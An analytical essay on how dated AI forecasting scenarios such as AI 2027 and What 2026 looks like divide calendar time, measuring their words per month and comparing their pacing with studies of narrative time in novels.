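# Time steps, compression and stopping points in dated AI scenarios

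## What dated AI scenarios are and how they are written

A dated AI scenario is a story about the future of artificial intelligence, told in calendar order, with a year or month at the head of each part. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who went on to work at OpenAI, wrote an early one, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), which has one part for each year from 2022 to 2026. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which has twelve parts for 2027 alone, one for each month, counting the two that come after the story splits into alternative endings.

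A dated scenario needs a time step, which is the amount of calendar time each dated part covers. It also needs a stopping point, which is the last date the story describes, even if the writer expects events to continue after it. Both choices can change how fast AI seems to be moving, even to a reader who ignores the headings.

The first two scenarios had much the same purpose. Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wanted to write as realistic a future history as he could, and he posted it to the forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021. The 2025 team gave its goal as "predictive accuracy". A third scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, followed in July 2026 and goes year by year. *AI 2040* describes itself as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It tries to predict what would happen if the US government took its advice. In the scenario, American and Chinese action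 delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which explains the title (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

### Terms for fast progress

*AI 2027* defines superintelligence as an AI system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Its writers' other definitions vary slightly. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that such a system would also be faster and cheaper than people, while the definition in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a statistical model of AI progress, covers only "virtually all" cognitive tasks.

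Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and its speed is measured by the calendar time it takes. People can disagree about when takeoff begins, because "roughly human-level" is imprecise. In the ending of *AI 2027* where the race continues, an AI that can do all the coding of an AI company's best engineer arrives in March 2027, an AI that can do all of the research arrives in August, and superintelligence arrives in December. Takeoff lasts nine months if it begins with the coder and four if it begins with the researcher.

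People expect AI to advance so quickly because they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI does most AI research and progress speeds up as better systems do better research. Kokotajlo calls the automation of this research recursive self-improvement. He thinks it has already begun in part, since AI writes much of the code at the leading companies.

The singularity is the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future very hard to foresee. Kokotajlo sometimes uses the word to mean the intelligence explosion, but that is an event in AI research rather than a limit on forecasting. Smarter-than-human AI could arrive slowly, without an explosion, and forecasters might still be unable to predict what happens afterward.

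AI 2027 measures the research speedup with an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, for example, a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time experiments take to run, so it doesn't measure how fast the AI types or thinks.

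The multiplier applies only to algorithms, meaning better ways of turning computing power into performance. By the authors' account that is about half of AI progress. The other half comes from using more computing power, and a multiplier does nothing to speed that up. When the multiplier in the story reaches 10, they put the speedup of AI progress as a whole at about 5. (A plain average of 10 for one half and 1 for the other gives 5.5. By the same sum, a multiplier of 1.5 speeds up the whole by only a quarter.)

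The multiplier is also relative to the speed of human researchers, and a large one may not last. Suppose the amount of computation needed to train a model of some fixed quality has been halving every year, and the multiplier then jumps to 100. The amount would now halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten more years, the AI researchers would make the same progress and hit the same limits in 18 to 37 days.

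### How a dated scenario differs from other ways of describing the future

A scenario has to pick one date for an event, while a probability forecast spreads belief over many. *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, gives a central estimate of April 2028 for superintelligence, with a range from June 2027 to beyond 2100, assuming the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. In the *AI 2027* story, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and the text at that point doesn't indicate how wide the range is.

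In exchange, the scenario shows how events connect. A probability distribution over the arrival date of superintelligence leaves out what a government would know six months earlier and how it might respond. A story that covers those six months has to include some account of both, even if the account is wrong.

The drawback is that the story as a whole becomes very improbable. Its probability is the probability of the first part, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If each of five yearly parts had an even chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole would have one chance in 32. Real parts contain dozens of claims, so their chances are much lower. Jasmine Sun put this objection to Kokotajlo in an interview, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, and he agreed that the chance of literally this scenario is "extremely small". He hopes for broad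 similarity, and for more scenarios by other people, so that readers see a tree of possibilities instead of one branch.

Scenarios are also harder to revise than numerical forecasts. A forecaster can publish new numbers, but each month in a story builds on the months before it, so moving one early event means rewriting everything after it. By December 2025, the team's statistical model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The authors kept the 2027 headings and added notes about their later views.

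A set of alternative futures differs from a dated scenario, in which the timing is a large part of the claim. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank CFG, describes several worlds. One of them, "Plateau", explores what would happen if AI progress stalled. CFG began with a systematic stage, then drafted the scenarios and got feedback from outside experts. A set like this doesn't need dates, because readers use it to compare worlds and see which policies work across them. The distinction isn't always sharp, since "Plateau" mentions 2026, 2027 and 2029, but those years mark stages in a world that follows from a premise.

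Dates also separate these scenarios from most fiction about AI. Kokotajlo recalls a writing workshop where some people, like him, started in the present and attached dates to events, while others wrote a day in the life of a character in 2035. He likes the stories of AI catastrophe by the researcher Paul Christiano, but complained in *What 2026 looks like* that they give no dates, durations or other numbers. With dates, two authors can compare their stories, find the year in which the stories diverge, and later see who was right. Kokotajlo told Sun that even a one-page scenario written in two hours makes this possible.

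### Writing one period at a time

The 2021 scenario grew out of an online workshop that the forecasting group AI Impacts ran that June. In the announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, the organisers asked people to write plausible future histories, criticise the implausible parts of one another's, revise them and repeat. Kokotajlo added the rule that a writer should start with a history of 2022, then condition on it (treat it as having happened) to write a history of 2023, and so on for each later year.

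Kokotajlo meant this as a remedy for stories written backwards, in which the author starts with an ending and arranges events to reach it. An author who works forwards can arrive at events they didn't expect, as Kokotajlo did in a passage on chatbots. He reasons that if everyone is talking to chatbots by some year, people will ask them about their feelings and opinions. Companies may respond by training them to give bland official answers, but users will find those dull, and the companies will come under pressure to put some personality back. He says he would not have thought of any of this if he hadn't been going year by year and asking what each development would lead to.

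The 2025 team used the same procedure but put in far more work. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it all and started again. Kokotajlo told Sun that when they got to 2027, they would pause to run war games, exercises in which people play out the decisions of companies and governments, and take ideas from the results. They ran about 25 of these exercises, and more than 100 people gave feedback. He guesses that he spent two months working half time on the 2021 piece, and that five people worked full time for more than half a year on *AI 2027*.

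Only parts of these scenarios were written this way. The team wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* first, as the most plausible continuation. For the other ending, they started with an outcome they wanted to depict, humans staying in control, and worked partly backwards by asking what would most likely lead there from the same branching point. *AI 2040* goes further by fixing the American government's choices in advance and using the forward method for the consequences.

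The procedure also has a weakness, because choosing the likeliest next step each time may not produce the likeliest story. Suppose next year will go one of two ways, A with a 60% chance or B with a 40% chance. After A, three continuations are equally likely. After B, one continuation has a 90% chance. An author who moves a year at a time picks A and then one of its three continuations, which gives a two-year story with a 20% chance of being right. The likeliest story through B has a 36% chance, and an author who treated the two years as a single period and compared whole stories would have chosen it. People do look ahead as they write, and a team that discards a full draft and starts over has seen where its early choices lead. Still, the length of the period can affect what happens in the story as well as how finely the author tells it.

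### Why the method needs a time step and a stopping point

An author can't treat the first period as having happened until it is over, so they have to decide where it ends before they start. They must judge how much can change before they should stop and ask again what follows. A long period can contain many causes and reactions, which the author has to work out all at once. Short periods let the author follow reactions as they occur, but they take more work, and when little is changing there may be nothing to report.

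The periods an author works in needn't match the published headings. Kokotajlo recalls that the team worked through the end of 2024, then 2025, then 2026. The published text divides 2025 and 2026 into shorter periods, with headings such as "Mid 2025" and "Early 2026".

An author who writes backwards knows the ending from the start, but one who writes forwards by repeating the same step needs some other reason to stop. The story may have reached an outcome that seems final, or the author may be unable to make a sensible guess about what comes next, or may have run out of time or nerve. In 2021 Kokotajlo planned to continue until "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." and posted the years to 2026 so that readers' comments could help him with 2027. He didn't publish the promised sequel while he was at OpenAI, where, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he was less free to speculate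 in public. The story's last date is therefore not evidence that he expected anything to end, or even slow down, in 2026.

Sometimes a scenario includes a date mainly because the format requires one. *AI 2040* acknowledges uncertainty about how much time remains, then says that "for purposes of writing a concrete scenario, we need a concrete timeline". Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team chose 2030 as the year superintelligence would arrive without a deal partly because they had already done 2027 and wanted their scenarios to differ. That year was Larsen's median estimate, but it is later than Kokotajlo expects. The date in the title is tied even less closely to a forecast. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote some of *AI 2040*, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the intelligence explosion comes soon after the AIs receive some powers of government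 in 2040 "just for narrative flow". He says that if the AIs of that time thought they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, he would give them until 2100.

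## Measuring how a scenario spends its words on time

A scenario can cover a year in one paragraph or in ten pages. Its headings show how it divides the calendar, but not how much text each period gets. To measure that, a reader has to compare the time that passes in the story with the amount of text that describes it.

The French literary theorist Gérard Genette described narrative speed by comparing story time, measured in hours and years, with the length of the text, measured in lines and pages. The ratio can change from one paragraph to the next. *Why Literary Time is Measured in Minutes* (Underwood 2018) explains three of Genette's categories. In a scene, reading takes roughly as long as the events would. In a summary, a few sentences cover weeks or months, such as a hero's recovery from an illness. In an ellipsis, the text skips over time that must have passed in the story. Genette's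 fourth category is the pause, where the text continues with description or commentary while no story time passes.

Dated scenarios are almost entirely summary. *AI 2027* comes closest to a scene in November 2027, when the leaders of OpenBrain, the fictional company at the centre of the story, ask the President "Why stop when we are winning?" and he nods. That exchange would take a few seconds, while the text around it covers a month. An ellipsis comes soon afterwards, between the end of the December 2027 part and the next part, which opens with "It is now mid-2028." The pauses, where no time passes in the story, are mostly in expandable boxes that explain technical points.

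### Terms for measuring a scenario

Narrative pace is the number of words a scenario uses per month it describes, so a 600-word part about one year has a pace of 50 words per month. A higher number means a slower story, because the reader takes longer to get through each month.

Compression means covering a long stretch of time in few words, which gives a low narrative pace. At the extreme it becomes a gap, a stretch of time that the story skips.

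The length of a part equals its time step multiplied by its narrative pace. An author can therefore raise the pace by shortening the step while keeping the parts as long as before, as *AI 2027* mostly does, or by keeping the step and writing longer parts, as Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* does.

### A changing step

The table gives approximate word counts, made by hand, for the race version of *AI 2027*. They cover the main text but not the boxes, chart labels or footnotes. Headings such as "Mid 2025" have no exact boundaries, so the table treats each as four months, since the scenario divides 2026 into three parts.

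| Part | Months | Words | Words per month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mid 2025 | 4 | 222 | 56 |
| Late 2025 | 4 | 761 | 190 |
| Early 2026 | 4 | 265 | 66 |
| Mid 2026 | 4 | 449 | 112 |
| Late 2026 | 4 | 214 | 54 |
| January 2027 | 1 | 407 | 407 |
| February 2027 | 1 | 361 | 361 |
| March 2027 | 1 | 294 | 294 |
| April 2027 | 1 | 505 | 505 |
| May 2027 | 1 | 336 | 336 |
| June 2027 | 1 | 211 | 211 |
| July 2027 | 1 | 389 | 389 |
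| August 2027 | 1 | 946 | 946 |
| September 2027 | 1 | 862 | 862 |
| October 2027 | 1 | 1,063 | 1,063 |
| November 2027 | 1 | 651 | 651 |
| December 2027 | 1 | 528 | 528 |
| 2028 | 12 | 618 | 52 |
| 2029 | 12 | 454 | 38 |
| 2030 | 12 | 180 | 15 |
| Closing glance at 2035 | 60 | 158 | 3 |

Two-thirds of the words describe 2027, which is less than a tenth of the time covered. The scenario averages about 96 words a month up to the end of 2026, 546 in 2027, and 35 from 2028 to 2030. The four-month assumption makes little difference. If the first part started in April 2025, when the scenario was published, the early average would be 91.

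The parts are fairly similar in length, averaging 382 words before 2027, 546 during it and 417 in the three years after it. When the pace rises 5.7-fold at the start of 2027, the shorter time step accounts for a factor of 4 and the longer parts for only 1.4. When the pace falls about 16-fold at the end of the year, the longer time step accounts for a factor of 12. If an author writes a few hundred words under every heading, the choice of headings largely determines the pace.

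The pace also changes a good deal while the step stays at one month. The parts average 358 words from January to July and 810 from August to December. Their length doesn't follow the speed of AI progress very closely. June is the shortest part of the year, though by then OpenBrain's algorithms are improving ten times as fast as they would without AI. August is more than four times as long, mostly because it describes officials in Washington and Beijing drawing up contingency plans, discussing a treaty and thinking about military strikes. Few of these things happen.

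A high word count can also come from a pause. The Late 2025 part has the highest pace of any before 2027, but three of its paragraphs explain how companies train a model and give it rules to follow. An author has to put that explanation somewhere, and it would be just as true in any other month. Leaving out the boxes removes most of the pauses, but not ones like this in the main text. (Counting the boxes would make 2027 stand out even more, because most of them fall in that year.)

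The 2028 part begins in the middle of the year and covers the previous six months with only a remark about how much the AIs have done in that time and a brief mention of China's leading AI in early 2028. This gap doesn't show in the headings, which run from December 2027 straight to 2028. A larger gap comes at the end, where the main events finish in mid-2030, the AIs' robots begin spreading through the solar system, and the next date is 2035. The scenario therefore stops in 2035, though one could fairly say that the main story stops five years earlier.

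### A fixed step

*What 2026 looks like* keeps a yearly step throughout, so any change in its pace comes from the length of the parts.

| Part | Months | Words | Words per month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 12 | 343 | 29 |
| 2023 | 12 | 327 | 27 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1,141 | 95 |
| 2025 | 12 | 650 | 54 |
| 2026 | 12 | 1,911 | 159 |

These are also approximate hand counts. They include short notes that Kokotajlo added after posting, 58 words for 2022 and 72 for 2024. Without the notes, the pace for 2022 would be 24.

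In Kokotajlo's story, the pace in 2026 is 5.8 times the pace in 2023, though the headings don't reflect the change. The increase is about as large as the one in *AI 2027* when its time step shrinks from four months to one.

The length of each year's part doesn't track how much is happening in AI. In the 2024 part, companies stop training bigger models and the excitement begins to fade, yet that part is three and a half times as long as the one for 2023, when "the hype is insane". The extra words go mostly to propaganda and censorship, which take more explaining than a larger model does. The 2025 part opens with what Kokotajlo calls a major milestone, AIs that play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts, yet it is almost 50% shorter than the 2024 part. Most of the 2026 part is about propaganda, censorship and what chatbots learn to say about their own feelings.

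Some of those words also describe other years. The 2024 part refers back to the chatbots of the 2010s, and the 2026 part refers to a time "until around 2024 or so" when personal assistants and chatbots were separate products. Counting by heading assigns all of these words to the year in the heading. This is a reasonable simplification for a text of this kind, but it slightly overstates how many words describe the later years.

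Both scenarios cover 2026, which allows a direct comparison. *AI 2027* divides the year into three parts and spends 928 words on it, or 77 words a month. *What 2026 looks like* covers it in a single part but spends 1,911 words, or 159 a month, about twice as many. This is probably because 2026 was the last year covered by the scenario Kokotajlo published in 2021, while for the *AI 2027* team it led up to the year they cared about most.

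### Date labels, events and precision

A story's headings don't show how much happens in it or how sure its authors are of their dates, though monthly headings can make it look busier and its authors surer than yearly headings would. Suppose an author covers 2027 in twelve monthly parts and describes two events a month. The last event, in December, is the arrival of an AI that can do all AI research. The author thinks there is an 80% chance that the real arrival will fall within a particular range of dates.

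| Version | Headings for 2027 | Events per month | Width of the 80% range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 12 | 2 | 2 years |
| Fewer headings | 1 | 2 | 2 years |
| Fewer events | 12 | 1 | 2 years |
| Less certain author | 12 | 2 | 10 years |

The version with fewer headings replaces the months with a single "2027" at the top and keeps every sentence of the story. The version with fewer events omits every other event and keeps all the headings. The less certain author's version is word for word the same as the original, so a reader could tell them apart only if the author published the range somewhere else.

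*AI 2027* uses one-month headings for both sequences of events and ongoing situations. In February 2027, OpenBrain shows its new model to the government, China steals it, the President orders cyberattacks in return, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. The June section describes researchers who wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress and try to keep up. Its main text includes no event that a newspaper could report as happening on a particular day.

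The monthly headings are also much more precise than the forecast behind them. AI 2027 calls it plausible that the AI progress it places in 2027 will happen "up to ~5x slower or faster", so the story's twelve months could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Even within the story, a heading can cover more than its month. OpenBrain builds the model Agent-3 in March, and its strengths and weaknesses become clearer "after months of testing" in the part headed April.

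Events are harder to count than words. In February the President considers taking over OpenBrain but decides to wait, and careful readers could disagree about whether that is an event. A word count avoids this disagreement, but it measures the authors' attention, which may go to something that takes an afternoon or never happens in the scenario.

The headings in Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* count time from an event instead of using calendar dates. This keeps the durations and drops the claim about when they begin. The race version of *AI 2027* could present its milestones the same way. If the superhuman coder arrives in month 0, an AI that can do all AI research follows in month 5, one vastly better at it than the best human researcher in month 8, and superintelligence in month 9. Someone who expects the coder in 2032 could then accept or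 reject those intervals without first settling the starting date. The drawback is that the passing of years can't be evidence against such a story until its first event has happened.

### How novels compare

Underwood measured how much time passes on a page of English-language fiction. He and two graduate students, Sabrina Lee and Jessica Mercado, split ninety novels from a span of almost three hundred years among themselves. They chose some novels because they were bestsellers or classics and others at random from a large digital library. From each novel they took sixteen passages of about 250 words, a little less than a page. Four came from the first and last 500 words, and a computer chose the other twelve at random from the middle.

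The three then used a few rules to estimate how much time each passage covered. Time that passes during a break in the narration counts. If the monster in *Frankenstein* talks for an hour about a month of his life, and the passage falls entirely inside his account, the passage counts as a month. If a character mentions her childhood in a short speech that begins and ends within the passage, the speech counts as the minute or two she spends speaking.

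In the early eighteenth century, 250 words of fiction covered several days on average, and by the early twentieth they covered about thirty minutes. Underwood calls this a hundredfold compression of time because each page covers less time, whereas in a dated scenario compression means that each page covers more. After that, the slowing levels off and may reverse slightly. Genette had credited Marcel Proust with cutting out summary and placing one scene directly after another, which would date the change to about when it ends in these figures. The trend was the same in the classics, the bestsellers and the novels chosen at random.

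If fifteen passages from a novel cover half an hour each and a sixteenth covers ten years, their ordinary average is about seven and a half months, which describes none of them. Underwood averages the logarithms of the durations instead, which gives about an hour for this example. The pace still varies so much within each book and each century that a reader would be unlikely to notice the trend from memory, or to show it by quoting a passage or two.

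The scenario counts convert to the same unit if we ask how much calendar time an average 250 words covers.

| Text | Time covered by 250 words |
|---|---:|
| *What 2026 looks like*, 2022–2023 | 9 months |
| *What 2026 looks like*, 2026 | 7 weeks |
| *AI 2027*, mid-2025 to late 2026 | 11 weeks |
| *AI 2027*, 2027 | 2 weeks |
| *AI 2027*, 2028–2030 | 7 months |
| Early eighteenth-century novels | several days |
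| Early twentieth-century novels | 30 minutes |

The comparison is rough. Underwood warns that durations depend on the size of the passage, so multiplying an hour a page by two hundred pages doesn't give the time span of a novel. The scenario figures come from dividing the months covered by a whole group of parts by the number of words in them, so they include any skipped time. They are also ordinary averages, which tend to be longer than averages of logarithms.

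The differences are large enough to hold despite this. Even in 2027, where *AI 2027* slows down most, a page covers several times as much time as a page of an early eighteenth-century novel, and hundreds of times as much as one from the early twentieth. At thirty minutes for every 250 words, narrating 2027 would take more than four million words. The monthly parts are slow only compared with the yearly ones. Slow narration doesn't always feel slow, though. Underwood suspects that pacing is part of what students mean when they say that contemporary fiction has more action than older books, even though less time passes on each page.

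## Why time steps shorten as AI progress accelerates

The simplest reason to shorten a scenario's time steps is that more happens each month when AI is improving faster. If every step covers a year, each part of the scenario has to describe more change than the one before. Progressively shorter steps can keep the amount of change in each part about the same.

### Equal progress in each part

To turn this into a rule, an author needs a unit of progress that doesn't depend on the calendar. One such unit is a month of ordinary progress, the amount researchers would make in a month without AI help. If AI triples the speed of research, a calendar month contains three months of ordinary progress.

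If every part is to contain the same amount of progress, P, the calendar time it covers must be P divided by the AI R&D progress multiplier, m:

step = P / m

When P is six months, the step is four months at a multiplier of 1.5, two months at 3, about 18 days at 10 and less than four days at 50.

Six months is a convenient value for testing *AI 2027* because its Early 2026 part covers about four months at a multiplier of 1.5, which equals about six months of ordinary algorithmic progress. The table shows what would happen if every later part also contained six months of algorithmic progress. The last two columns give the progress each part actually contains, in months of ordinary progress.

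| Part | Multiplier | Actual step | Step under the rule | Algorithms | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 4 months | 4 months | 6 | 5 |
| January 2027 | 3 | 1 month | 2 months | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | 4 | 1 month | 6 weeks | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | 10 | 1 month | 18 days | 10 | 5.5 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 1 month | 7 days | 25 | 13 |
| September 2027 | 50 | 1 month | under 4 days | 50 | 25.5 |

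A monthly part contains three months of ordinary algorithmic progress in January and about 50 in September. Between early 2026 and September 2027 the multiplier rises 33-fold, but the step shortens only fourfold, all at the start of 2027. That change is bigger than the rule requires at that point, because OpenBrain's older model, Agent-1, can double the pace of research by then and its new one, Agent-2, can triple it, so steps of two or three months would have been short enough. A one-month step is exactly right at a multiplier of 6, which OpenBrain passes between March and June, and is too long after that.

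The story doesn't state a multiplier for every month, so a cautious way to count is to apply each one until the next appears. By that count, the first five months of 2027 contain 18 months of ordinary progress, enough for three parts under the rule, and the story has five. The next four months contain 95 months of ordinary progress, enough for about sixteen parts, but the story has four. Even weekly parts would be too few by September, when OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week.

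These figures exaggerate the mismatch somewhat, because the multiplier leaves out computing power. The last column of the table includes it, using a plain average of the two halves of AI progress. (This gives slightly higher figures than the notes to *AI 2027*, which put the overall speedup at about 2 when the multiplier is 4.) On this measure, Early 2026 and June 2027 contain almost the same amount of progress, but September still contains about five times as much as Early 2026, instead of eight, so the steps still shorten too little.

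If progress is measured by results instead of research done, one could argue that the time steps shorten too much. Suppose an author gave one part to each of the story's four milestones, from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. The milestones are five months, three months and one month apart, so a monthly step is shorter than two of the three intervals. The two measures disagree because later results take more research to reach.

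### What the scenario's authors say

*AI 2027* doesn't give a reason for switching to monthly headings. It does use the rule's arithmetic, but to date events. To forecast the time between two milestones, it estimates how long the software work would take if only humans did it, then shortens the estimate to allow for AI help. This amounts to dividing P by m, with a different P for each milestone. The resulting dates don't determine how often the story needs a heading.

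A box just before the January 2027 section of *AI 2027* comes close to explaining why the time steps shorten. For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended straight lines on graphs of computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 the effects of AI "start to compound", and the team raised its guesses for the trends. The box is meant to explain why the forecast becomes less certain, but it also shows that the monthly sections begin where the team's forecasting method changed. On the day *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, that nothing very interesting happens in 2025, when trends continue much as before.

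The early steps are also long partly because *AI 2027* leaves out smaller model releases "for brevity". The main releases in the story are about eight months apart, but according to a note, OpenBrain would really release models more often.

The closest thing to a stated reason for uneven steps is in the prompt for a workshop that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland ran when work on *AI 2027* began. Romeo Dean, one of the co-authors, later published the prompt in his own scenario, *A 2032 Takeoff Story*. Participants had two hours to write a scenario in five stages, starting in the present and ending with either the arrival of superintelligence or an explanation of why it wouldn't arrive by 2074. Each stage could cover three months or ten years, and the lengths could differ. In one example, the first stage ends in 2030, the second ends in 2040, and the other three all take place in 2041, which according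 to the prompt "might make sense for a fast-takeoff scenario".

That advice encourages writers with a fixed number of parts to put more of them where events move fastest. It doesn't require each part to cover equal progress, and uneven stages are only one of the options.

Dean's own story moves in two-year steps until 2032. Near the start, the revenue of the four leading American AI companies is almost 0.1% of the world economy. It reaches about 1% in the part for 2028–2030, and the next part is titled "The 10% AI Economy", so each step covers roughly a tenfold increase. If something grows by the same factor every year, equal steps contain equal proportional growth, and an author has to shorten them only when the growth rate itself rises.

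In Dean's story, the length of the coding tasks that AI can handle grows at an increasing rate, doubling every eight months in 2030, every six months in 2031, and every month from late 2032. In the fast-takeoff branch that follows, Dean starts dating events by the month and in one case by the week.

### Other explanations for the monthly parts

The monthly steps in 2027 probably weren't chosen because people have more decisions to make that year. October does fit that explanation, since Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up a joint committee to oversee OpenBrain. But February is just as crowded at a multiplier of about 3, while June has almost no political decisions at a multiplier of 10. April is mostly about the company's efforts to train and test one model. If decisions had determined the steps, April and June would probably have been merged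 with the months around them.

Human decisions better explain why the steps stop shortening. In May, a government contract gives OpenBrain's staff two months to get security clearances. In July, outside evaluators get a new model one week before its release. Faster AI research doesn't speed up this kind of work much. If September had been split into eight parts of less than four days each, officials would have had no time to respond to one part before the next began. The AIs would have had plenty of time, since a year passes every week inside the AI workforce, but the story follows the human calendar. The authors don't give this explanation themselves.

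The team also had unusually detailed numbers to work from. Scott Alexander told Patel that the scenario was "a giant, giant spreadsheet" when he first read it, and Kokotajlo added that the website tracks the multiplier and other statistics beside the text as the reader scrolls. Numbers like these made monthly parts easier to write, but they did not determine where those parts would start. The team also had forecasts of test scores, spending and computing power for 2025 and 2026, yet it covered those years in longer parts.

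The order of some events also matters. China obtains Agent-2 in February, a month before OpenBrain builds Agent-3, so Chinese researchers have to start from the older model. An author could show this order in a section covering a whole year by writing "then", but would find it harder to convey the size of the American lead, which the story measures in months.

In mid-2026, China's leading company is about six months behind OpenBrain, which equals nine months of ordinary progress at a multiplier of 1.5. In September 2027 it is only two months behind, but OpenBrain has made about 35 months of ordinary progress in the previous two months (10 in July and 25 in August), so the gap in algorithms is almost four times as large. OpenBrain's leaders have this two-month lead in mind when they consider pausing their newest model. Readers need to know roughly how much can happen in two months to follow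 their reasoning, and a single part for 2027 would make this hard to see. This is a stronger reason for monthly parts than the order of events alone.

Dramatic interest is another motive, and the only one an author has stated. Alexander told Patel that many people find it crazy to expect superintelligence within a few years when the AI they know is a chatbot. The team wanted to supply the "transitional fossils" between the two, month by month, so that the outcome would "feel earned". He called this the easy part, since the team also wanted to be right. This motive doesn't explain why the team chose months over weeks, but it explains the June entry quite well, since August would be harder to believe if the reader hadn't seen OpenBrain's researchers falling behind their own AIs.

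The time step seems to change once rather than shrink continuously. The scenario divides each year into thirds until AI begins to speed up its own development, then switches to months, probably because the story needed a finer step and the month was the next familiar unit down. It keeps monthly steps while the multiplier goes from 3 to 50, probably because the people in the story still live by the ordinary calendar. Apart from Alexander's remark about making the outcome feel earned, these explanations are inferences from the text.

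### The comparison with numerical integration

Similarly, many computer programs that trace a curve from its rate of change shorten their steps automatically. This is called adaptive numerical integration.

Suppose a program estimates how far a car has travelled by reading its speed at the start of each time step and assuming that the speed stays constant until the next reading. Its error for each step is half the acceleration times the square of the step's length. When the car accelerates at 2 metres per second per second, a one-second step gives an error of one metre. At 8 metres per second per second, the program has to halve the step to keep the error at one metre. A program can check its step length by computing the same stretch twice, once with a full step and once with two half steps. If the answers differ by too much, it shortens the step.

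An author who rarely updates the speed of research makes the same kind of error. Applying the January 2027 multiplier of 3 until the end of September gives 27 months of ordinary progress, while updating the multiplier each time *AI 2027* states a new one gives 113 months.

The comparison also shows a limit of the equal-progress rule. A car travelling at a steady 200 kilometres an hour covers a lot of ground, but the program can follow it in one long step because its speed isn't changing. If AI research settled at 50 times its normal speed, the program could lengthen its steps again, but an author who kept to the equal-progress rule would still be writing parts that each cover less than four days.

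The comparison fails in one respect, because smaller steps don't give an author new information. The program gets a new reading of the car's speed every time it stops, but an author who divides August into four just has to make four guesses about what a president would do instead of one. The author has no equivalent of the two half steps for checking which guess is nearer the truth, and every extra guess could also be wrong. Stopping more often can help authors notice what follows from their earlier guesses, as it did for Kokotajlo with chatbots in 2021, but that only draws out what they already believe. The closest thing to a new reading is in the research speedup itself, where the team can calculate with a model, though the result is only as good as the model.

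### Distance in years and distance in technology

If a month can contain years of ordinary progress, calendar time is a poor measure of how far ahead a scenario looks. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked Kokotajlo how much the accuracy of *What 2026 looks like* should count in favour of *AI 2027*. He replied, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." *AI 2027* was arguably easier to predict because it covered a shorter period, but it covered more technological change.

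Kokotajlo explained this by listing the transitions in each story. The 2021 scenario goes from AI that predicts text to AI that generates it, then to AI that reasons in written steps, and then to agents. *AI 2027* starts from there and adds large organisations of agents, models that keep learning as they work, completely new designs and the intelligence explosion. He thought *AI 2027* "maybe" had more transitions than the 2021 scenario. The count depends on what qualifies as a transition, since a large organisation of agents could be a new kind of system or just more agents.

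Counting months of ordinary progress gives a rougher but more explicit comparison. *What 2026 looks like* covers about 65 months, from August 2021 to the end of 2026, and all of them count as ordinary progress because it has no multiplier. *AI 2027* covers only 30 months from its publication to the end of September 2027. Those 30 months contain about 140 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, assuming no speedup in 2025, a multiplier of 1.5 throughout 2026 and the 113 months already counted for 2027. Averaging in computing power at its normal rate of growth lowers the total to 85. By either figure, *AI 2027* covers more technological progress by September 2027 than *What 2026 looks like* does by its end, in less than half the calendar time.

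From August 2027, each monthly part of *AI 2027* contains more progress than a yearly part of the 2021 scenario, even with computing power included. Kokotajlo's success with yearly steps is therefore weaker evidence about those months than their short length might suggest. The difference in progress per part is greatest in the second half of *AI 2027*, where Collier found some events intuitively implausible.

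### Steps that lengthen with distance

Some authors lengthen their steps instead. L Rudolf L, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, divided *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* into parts covering 2025–2027, 2027–2030 and 2030–2040, followed by a short look beyond 2040. It was online by March 2025, shortly before *AI 2027*.

The first three parts cover about two, three and ten years in roughly 8,000, 7,000 and 5,500 words, so the coverage falls from about 330 words per month of story time to 190 and then 45. L divides each part into sections by theme, such as the software business, mathematics and governments. Each section has its own chronology, and some run past the end of the period. The mathematics section in the first part, for example, continues to a breakthrough in physics in 2028 and a Nobel Prize in 2030. L can therefore follow one subject for as long as necessary, but the reader has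 to piece together what else was happening at the time.

AI research speeds up early in this story as well. Anthropic's internal estimate of its productivity gain from AI rises from 25% in 2025 to 60% by mid-2026. This suggests a starting point similar to the one in *AI 2027*, though it isn't the same measure as that scenario's multiplier. By 2028, Anthropic has AIs that are superhuman at coding, mathematics and AI research. They don't cause a rapid takeoff, because their research still depends on experiments that need a lot of computing power.

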